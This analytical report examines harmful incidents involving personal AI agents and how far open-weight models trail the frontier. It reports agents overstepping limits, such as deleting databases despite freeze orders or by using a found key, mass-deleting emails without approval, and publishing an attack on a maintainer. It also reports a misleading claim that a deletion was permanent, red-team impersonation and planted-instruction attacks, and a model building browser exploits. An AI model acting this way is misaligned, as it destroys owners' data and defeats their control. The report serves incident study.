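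The rush of agent products in China also faded quickly, according to ifanr, because easier installation didn't give ordinary people a reason to keep an agent running. TechSpot reported a similar change elsewhere by August, with OpenClaw serving a smaller, more committed group and Reddit users pointing newcomers to Hermes. If the casual users left first, the people still running OpenClaw in December were probably more experienced than January's users, and more likely to have chosen their model deliberately.

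## Which models were running when personal agents caused harm

Accounts of individual incidents, unlike token counts, sometimes show which model caused harm, because an owner or a victim has described what the agent did. This section covers four widely reported cases from July 2025 to April 2026.

OpenClaw can switch between several companies' models (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*), so knowing that an agent ran on OpenClaw is not enough to identify its model. The best evidence would be the owner's logs, followed by a statement from the owner.

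| Case | What the agent could do | What it did | Model | Evidence for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | write code and change the project's live database, under orders to change nothing | deleted the database | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together | a news report that gives no source |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | run commands on its own virtual machine, and post from its own GitHub account and blog | published an attack on a volunteer programmer | several, from several companies | an anonymous operator's statement, which names none of them |
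| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | read and delete email, under orders to wait for approval | deleted more than 200 emails | unknown | none |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | work on the company's test systems, though a key it found opened the whole hosting account | deleted the live database and its backups | Claude Opus 4.6 | the owner's statement |

### Two coding agents on Claude

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building a small app with the AI assistant from Replit, an online programming service. On 18 July he wrote on X that the assistant had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. In screenshots he shared, the assistant wrote that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025).

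The damage was smaller than it first looked. Lemkin believed the assistant when it told him the deletion was permanent, although Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that also restores databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, offered a refund and began separating test databases from live ones. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for a quickly built pet project. Lemkin later said that with more experience he would have challenged the assistant's report (Fortune, 2025).

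The Stack is also the source for which models were running, but it doesn't explain how it identified them, and Lemkin did not post his exact prompts. Even if the report is right, the command could have come from Sonnet, the weaker of the two.

The PocketOS case has better evidence. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes what happened to his company, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool that offers a choice of models, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It used a key it had found in an unrelated file, and its single request deleted the live database in nine seconds.

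Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. On Saturday morning his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours so that customers can reverse it. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but concedes that the set-up process made it easy to create a key with access to everything.

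Crane expected the vendors to tell him that he should have used a better model. He wrote that he was already running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship, and not Cursor's own small, fast model or one that Cursor had picked automatically to save money. Because he ruled out automatic selection, he is less likely to have been mistaken about which model was running. Crane was angry and had a reason to stress the model's strength, but Cursor could presumably check his statement against its records.

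Later reports add no independent evidence of which model was running. The AI Incident Database, which compiles its entries from press coverage, lists the deletion as Incident 1469 and describes the agent as "reportedly" running Opus 4.6. One of its reports only quotes Crane's sentence. Railway probably couldn't have identified the model either, because the request arrived with a valid key, as a request from an ordinary script would.

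Neither of these agents was a personal assistant of the OpenClaw kind. Crane was running a business, and Lemkin was testing a commercial product.

### Two OpenClaw agents on unknown models

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let an OpenClaw agent manage a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports.

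Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Willison reproduces a screenshot in which the agent keeps issuing delete commands while she asks what is going on. One command was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep.

Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long for the model. She believed the summary had lost her instruction to wait. She had also encouraged the agent to be proactive. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* reviews the public record and finds no session logs, full transcript or investigation by OpenClaw's developers, so her explanation is plausible but not independently confirmed.

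No account of the case names the model. Claude Opus is a reasonable guess because OpenClaw's developers were recommending it that month, but someone who works on AI at Meta could easily have been trying another model.

In the second OpenClaw case, in February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

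The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. Shambaugh quotes the statement at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to set up scheduled jobs to find science projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes and answer comments, and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, as The Decoder also reports. The agent stayed online for six more days.

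This is the clearest incautious deployment of the four, if the operator's statement is true. Shambaugh considered three possibilities and put odds on each:

- **75%:** the agent wrote and published the post without direction. The code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 continuous hours of activity, and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them.
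- **20%:** the operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, and there are no activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub.
- **5%:** a person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and pretended to be an agent.

The operator described switching between several models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, but did not name the models in the statement. Any of them could have written the post, and a provider looking for abuse would have seen only part of the agent's activity.

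One commenter on Shambaugh's blog assumed that the agent ran on Claude Opus, though the operator had not said so. The commenter argued that a person must have been steering the agent, because Opus loses track of much simpler stories.

### Which incidents become public

The two cases with named models both involve Claude. The other two involve OpenClaw but have no named model, so these incidents provide no direct evidence for or against claims about which models hobbyists run in OpenClaw.

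Even the named cases are a skewed sample. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all posted in English on X, and Shambaugh has a blog. Each had an audience, a well-known employer or a dramatic story that could attract reporters. The AI Incident Database works from press reports, so its coverage depends on what reporters choose to write about. Someone whose Tencent or Alibaba agent deleted their family photos would probably complain in Chinese on a Chinese app, and the case might never appear in an English-language list.

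Failures of popular closed models also get more publicity. More people use these models for coding, so more accidents involve them. A failure by the best model on sale is news, whereas a failure by a small free model mostly draws the reply that Crane was trying to head off, that the user should have chosen a better model. Customers can also complain publicly to a company, as Crane did to Railway's chief executive, but someone who wiped a disk with a free downloaded model has nobody to complain to and may prefer not to mention it.

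Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from people across companies and industries about agents that deleted live data, escaped their sandboxes or acted when told not to. Few of these reports become public cases. Sutter says they concern "top-shelf" agents and models, so his informal sample also leans towards leading products.

Crane's post lists other Cursor accidents without naming a model. One user asked the agent to find duplicate articles and lost the operating system, a dissertation and other personal data. Another typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands.

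Two named cases would be weak evidence even without this skew. If only half of all such incidents involved closed models, two incidents picked at random would both involve closed models a quarter of the time. The PocketOS case does show that a frontier model can cause this kind of damage even when its prompt contains rules against destructive actions.

### Claude and Kimi agents in one laboratory

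An experiment can avoid the publicity problem by giving different models the same harness and permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that came close to this, in which six OpenClaw agents ran for two weeks in February. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, which kept it away from anyone's personal files. Within it the agent had an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. It also had an email account and a place on a Discord chat server. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break the agents by impersonating owners, applying emotional pressure, planting instructions or wasting resources. Shapira and colleagues wrote up eleven cases, nearly all of them failures, and five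 further attempts in which the agents mostly held firm. Some examples:

| What a researcher did | Agents | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked the agent to keep a secret and then delete the email containing it | Ash | Kimi K2.5 | wiped its own email set-up, while the message stayed on the server |
| Asked for the text of the owner's recent emails | Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | sent them with a Social Security number and bank details |
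| Took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat | Ash | Kimi K2.5 | deleted its memory and settings files |
| Added rules to an outside document that the agent treated as its constitution | Ash | Kimi K2.5 | tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server |
| Asked for file listings and file transfers without being the owner | Doug, Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | mostly complied |
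| Sent about ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments | Doug, Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | let the mail server fill up without warning the owner |
| Asked the agent to edit stored emails directly | Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | refused |
| Claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts | Doug, Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | refused |

Ten of the cases describe a failure. Nine of these involve a Kimi agent and two involve the Claude agents, with one case involving both. These counts are weak evidence about the models. One agent, Ash, appears in seven of the ten cases, probably because the researchers spent more time on it. There were also twice as many Kimi agents as Claude agents, and the two groups had different owners and were on separate Discord servers. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that vulnerabilities exist and did not try to estimate how often each model fails.

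Comparisons between agents on the same model are more informative. One researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. When the owner later reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of recent work, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems. Mira then agreed to stop complying. The difference in their first responses must have come from their earlier conversations, their set-up files or chance.

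Ash's behaviour also varied from one chat to the next. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in a channel where Ash had already flagged him, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused. In a new private chat, with none of that history in the prompt, the same trick worked. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded this way, so a few refusals are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

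One problem did come from the choice of provider. Quinn's replies broke off with "An unknown error" when a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai or about research on censorship in DeepSeek's models. Shapira and colleagues attribute these errors to Moonshot's servers. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so an owner could use it through another host. That might prevent the cut-offs, but it would not remove any refusals Moonshot trained into the model.

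People also started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled jobs often failed to run until the team updated OpenClaw on 10 February. Even after the update, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions when their owners had told them to act independently. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, had set up scheduled jobs for almost everything.

Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural weakness of such agents, not a fixable bug. Still, the contest that OpenClaw's developers cited showed that attacks succeed more often against some models than others.

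### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, varied the model more systematically. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, for one week in the spring. A scheduled job ran each agent about 400 times to read and write posts, comment and vote.

One agent was a control with OpenClaw's default settings and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small-tier model. Four had different personality files, four had different models, and four had different operating rules and memory settings. All agents outside the model group ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study compares models using only five agents.

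| Model | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 96 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (control) | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |

The two Claude models wrote the most. Wilson and colleagues found no pattern separating expensive models from cheap ones, since Opus and GPT 5.4 differed from each other as much as either did from Qwen. The disagreement score is crude because it counts words such as "but", "however" and "actually", which often appear in sentences that express no disagreement.

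Personality files made a bigger difference than models:

| What differed between the four agents | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personality file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |

The longest average among the personality agents was 28 times the shortest, compared with 2.3 times among the models. Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality is the dominant influence. But they designed the four personalities to be as different as possible, and Oracle, the agent with the shortest average, nine words, had instructions to speak rarely. Without Oracle, the ratio falls to 3.1, not far above the 2.3 for models.

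The study also had only one agent for each setting, so it can't show how much two identical agents would have differed. Judging by Doug and Mira, they might differ a good deal. The wake-up message told the control to follow its personality file but told the model agents only to engage with the platform, so some of the gap between Gemini and the other models may come from that wording. Because every personality ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results also can't show whether a stronger model follows its personality file more faithfully.

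Wilson and colleagues mainly measured writing style, such as wordiness, rather than harm. Two agents had rules requiring them to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it, but the study didn't measure whether they avoided any bad actions. One of the two, Ghost, joined eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study.

In this OpenClaw set-up, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash could hold 200,000 tokens of conversation, compared with 130,000 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 128,000 for GPT 5.4. An agent on a model with a smaller limit has to compact its conversation sooner. If compaction did erase Yue's instruction, the model's limit and the quality of its summary may have affected what happened to Yue's inbox, as well as the model's judgement.

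### Model or instructions

Neither experiment measured how much of an agent's harmful behaviour comes from the model and how much from its instructions. Ash's case suggests that instructions matter. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 throughout, but it began trying to shut down other agents only after a researcher had written that behaviour into a document it trusted.

The incidents suggest that instructions don't reliably restrain agents. In three of the four, the agent had been given instructions limiting what it could do. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, Yue had told her agent to wait, and both Cursor's built-in rules and Crane's own restricted destructive commands. When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is good evidence that the rules were in the prompt, but poor evidence of why the model ignored them, because the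 model produced the explanation only after he asked for one.

These cases show that an agent, including one running Opus 4.6, may not follow its owner's instruction to be cautious, so a written "ask first" is a weaker safeguard than a block in the harness or a key with narrow permissions. They can't show how often such instructions fail, because an instruction that works doesn't lead to an incident.

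Wilson and colleagues reproduce OpenClaw's default personality file, which tells the agent to be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to "ask before acting externally". The file that MJ Rathbun's operator published has neither instruction. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God", tells it not to back down when it is right, and allows anything that isn't obnoxious or a leak of private information. An agent with the operator's file had much less reason to check with anyone before publishing than one with the default file. Wilson and colleagues used the default in the spring, and it may have changed since February.

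Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no jailbreak, meaning elaborate text that people use to get around a model's safety training. If the scenario he considers most likely is right, a few sentences of plain English could have led an ordinary model from a major provider to write the attack.

But the model may have written some of those sentences. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the file was most likely a mixture of the operator's lines and the agent's own edits. Wilson and colleagues locked their agents' personality files to prevent this kind of drift, which made the experiment cleaner but excluded one way the model can affect an agent's behavior. Because the operator published the file, researchers could test this directly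 by giving it to agents on several models, letting some of the agents edit it, rejecting their code many times, and counting how many publish an attack.

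## How far the agents' models trailed the frontier

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting back from the day an open-weight model became available to the first day a closed model reached the same score. For example, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Its lag at release was 64 days, the time since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

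By 3 December the lag had grown by 29 days to 93, because no open-weight model had done better. The closed frontier had moved to Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. Both lags measure how long ago closed models first reached the best open-weight model's level. They don't predict how long open-weight models will take to reach 368.

### Current figures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis index to measure each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones.

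Other measurements cover narrower skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch's results on hacking tests, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a study by Lyptus Research that rated hacking tasks by how long a person takes to complete them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

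| Measured by | Skill | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | general | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | general | June 2026 | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Raschka | general | December 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | hacking | 2026 | about 5.7 months |
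| AISI | hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart | hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they stop counting at different dates. Epoch counts its 6 to 7 months for hacking back from October. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to the end of August gives about four months, the lower end of AISI's range. AISI also counts from release to release, so the two organisations' estimates are closer than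 their headline figures. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The kind of task matters more. AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Two open-weight models had very different lags depending on the test:

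| Model | General index | AISI's short tasks | AISI's long attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months, level with GPT-5.4 | 4 months, level with Opus 4.6 | just under 7 months, level with Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 months, level with Opus 4.5 | more than 7 months, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. An agent that works overnight without supervision needs to sustain long plans, so the last column is probably a better guide to such an agent than the first, even if the agent is never used for hacking.

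Epoch's staff found something similar when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model got one attempt per task and no help. None reliably met the staff's standards, but the closed frontier models did well on clearly defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Open-weight models also look closer to the frontier on benchmarks that developers can see. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that they lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, and smaller companies may have more reason to chase a good score. The private figure could be too high, though, because researchers often run private tests through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower an open-weight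 model's score.

The measured gap can also depend on the index. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, has the widest gap in yaroslavvb's data, 9.8 months, because it only matched Claude 3 Opus there. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, V3 is well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first model to pass V3's level, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out only three and a half months before it. The index yaroslavvb used is built around today's hard tests, on which old models all do badly and their order is noisy.

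Epoch's scores are uncertain too. It gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 in spring 2026, with a range from 148 to 159. Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 at least five months before K2.6 came out, but if K2.6's true score were 148, the lag would be measured from GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before K2.6. Epoch also revises its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 142.4 in the October 2025 data to 147.2 in the spring data, an increase of more than half the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

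The lag also rises and falls over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a closed developer jumps ahead with a new technique, such as reasoning, and others then copy it. It finds that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. The average lag will therefore look worse just after a jump than late in the cycle.

### The agents' models by date

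The table below applies the same look-back rule to the agents, including those on closed models. The point gaps come from Epoch's scores, which don't cover every model, so some of the lags are rough estimates.

| Agent and date | Model | Model's release | Best public model that day | Gap on Epoch's index | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGPT, 30 March 2023 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0 | none |
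| Truth Terminal's first post, 17 June 2024 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | probably April 2024 | GPT-4o | about 3 points | 3 to 15 months |
| Truth Terminal endorses GOAT, 10 October 2024 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | April or July 2024 | o1-preview | about 9 points | 7 to 19 months |
| OpenClaw's surge, 30 January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 4 points | 0 to 6 months |
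| OpenClaw, 4 December 2026 | Step 5 Preview | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | no score | about 7 months |
| OpenClaw, 4 December 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | no score | 3 to 10 months |

AutoGPT's lag of zero assumes that GPT-4 chose its actions. If the model call hardcoded in one version of its code was typical, GPT-3.5 often chose them instead. The lag would then be about two weeks, because GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's best public model until sixteen days before AutoGPT came out. That short lag would understate the difference in ability, since GPT-4 completed more than six times as many household chores as GPT-3.5 in the AutoGPT tests.

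The range for Truth Terminal is wide because Epoch's score for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 125.7, falls between its scores for two 2023 versions of GPT-4, 126.0 and 121.8. Llama was 15 months behind in June 2024 if the stronger version counts as a match, and three months behind if the match is Claude 3 Opus. The model Ayrey first used was probably older and therefore a little weaker than Llama 3.1. By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was only 71 days behind at release, so much of Truth Terminal's lag came from its model's smaller size.

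Opus 4.5 appears to trail the frontier because it scores level with GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5 was almost six months old by late January. But the error ranges of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 overlap, and OpenClaw's developers valued Opus for assistant work and resistance to prompt injection, which a general score measures poorly. For those purposes, Opus 4.5 may well not have trailed at all.

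The estimate for Step 5 Preview is based on Kimi K3. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier at release, and AISI reported that its weights were due at the end of July, so frontier models reached its level in about late April. Step 5 Preview ranked among the top three open-weight models in September, when Kimi K3 was already out. If it was about as good as Kimi K3, then by December frontier models had reached its level seven months earlier.

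The upper end of the range for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's lag is based on V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February. DeepSeek now answers requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash, presumably because it considers the newer model at least as good. The lower end is the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model.

### Most users don't run the best open-weight model

Lag estimates usually describe the best open-weight model, but hobbyists often run a weaker model. Models with "Flash" in their names accounted for nearly half of OpenClaw's OpenRouter tokens in the month to 4 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was not among the top ten models, though its weights had been public for only a month.

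The most-used single model, StepFun's Step 5 Preview, is an exception. StepFun announced it as its flagship, with 600 billion parameters, in *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026). The company published the weights on 15 October, according to 智东西's *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026). That raises the open or probably open share of OpenClaw's OpenRouter traffic from 38% to about two thirds.

Even full-size open-weight models can trail the best open-weight model by a wide margin. In June, WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, while MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 44. Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The two 44-point models were 7 points behind the best open-weight model and 16 behind the frontier.

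Small models are further back. Epoch's spring scores include the hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the size Hugging Face recommended for a home machine:

| Model | Release | Epoch score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | almost 6 months |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | February 2026 | 144.9 | o3, April 2025 | about 10 months |

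These lags are minimums, because a closed model without an Epoch score could have reached the same level earlier. The ten-month lag is consistent with Epoch's August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. An owner who assumed the average lag of four months would have considerably overestimated a home model's capability.

Small closed models also trailed the frontier. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 148.7 in the same data, 7 points below GPT-5.4 and about level with Kimi K2.5. An owner who switched from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 to GPT-5.4 Mini would not have gotten a noticeably more capable agent.

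A model named "Flash" is also not necessarily small. Willison gives the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash as 304 billion parameters and notes that Artificial Analysis ranked it above MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, nearly as many as StepFun's flagship. Some of the "Flash" models that hobbyists rented in December were therefore probably stronger than the full-size open-weight models of the spring.

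### Do the late-2026 models match Opus 4.5?

A model can fall further behind the frontier and still be more capable than the one it replaced. AutoGPT ran on the best public model of its day and rarely finished a job, while an agent several months behind the frontier in December 2026 could do a great deal because the frontier had moved so far. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its score was 24 points above that of Opus 4.5, three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had just changed how it calculates the scores, but this moved them by only about one point on average.

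The best open-weight models caught up with Opus 4.5 in April 2026 by Epoch's measure. GLM-5.1 equalled its 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 passed it. For the models that OpenClaw users ran most in December, the evidence is less direct:

- **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:** I​ts predecessor V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Sonnet 4.6 outscores Opus 4.5 on Epoch's, 152.6 to 149.9. V4.1 Flash should therefore be at least as good as Opus 4.5 on general tests.
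- **Step 5 Preview:** StepFun reports that only GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 beat it on three benchmarks covering command-line work, finance and research. StepFun chose which results to publish, but Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview* also places the model 25th of 200. I​t very likely exceeds Opus 4.5 in general ability.

How the models compare on long tasks is less certain. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on the long simulated attacks. AISI ran those tests before V4.1 Flash came out, and the newer model may have closed the gap. GLM-5.2 did match Opus 4.5 on the long attacks, so an owner who runs its successor, GLM-5.3, probably has an agent at least as capable as those that ran on Opus in January.

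That agent would also cost less. At the developers' list prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 on Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro 28 cents. An owner can spend some of that saving on repeated attempts, which help with a coding problem but can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

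Models with equal scores on these indexes may not be equally safe, because none of the indexes measures resistance to prompt injection. That resistance was half the reason OpenClaw's developers recommended Opus 4.5. An owner who replaced Opus 4.5 with a cheaper model of the same ability may have given up some protection without noticing any difference in the agent's work.

A model's lag behind the frontier matters most when its agent faces someone with a better model, such as a scammer whose own agent runs on Fable 5.2. The damage an agent can do by itself depends more on its model's absolute ability. Deleting an inbox takes little skill, and Opus 4.6 was more than capable of wiping PocketOS's database in April. Any model that has since reached that level could do the same if given the same key.

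### What a lagging model can do

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented example of what a model several months behind the frontier can do. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested it on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on the version people were still using, without human help. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 in computing costs for each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12.

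This kind of attack used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. It is far beyond what most personal agents do. When the researchers tested GLM-5.3, it was 11 points behind the closed frontier on Epoch's hacking index and 5 behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities but much weaker safeguards.

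Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, so the $1,000 leaves out most of the work. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on, which should make similar attacks harder.

The experiment also used the full-size GLM-5.3. OpenClaw users sent about three times as many tokens to GLM 5.3 Flash as to the full model in the month to 4 December, so the result is better evidence of what some hobbyists could run than of what most of them ran. Ament and colleagues had told the model to find a way in. An owner who asks an agent to sort email gives it no such goal, but an agent that runs on the full model with a shell may still be able to get in.
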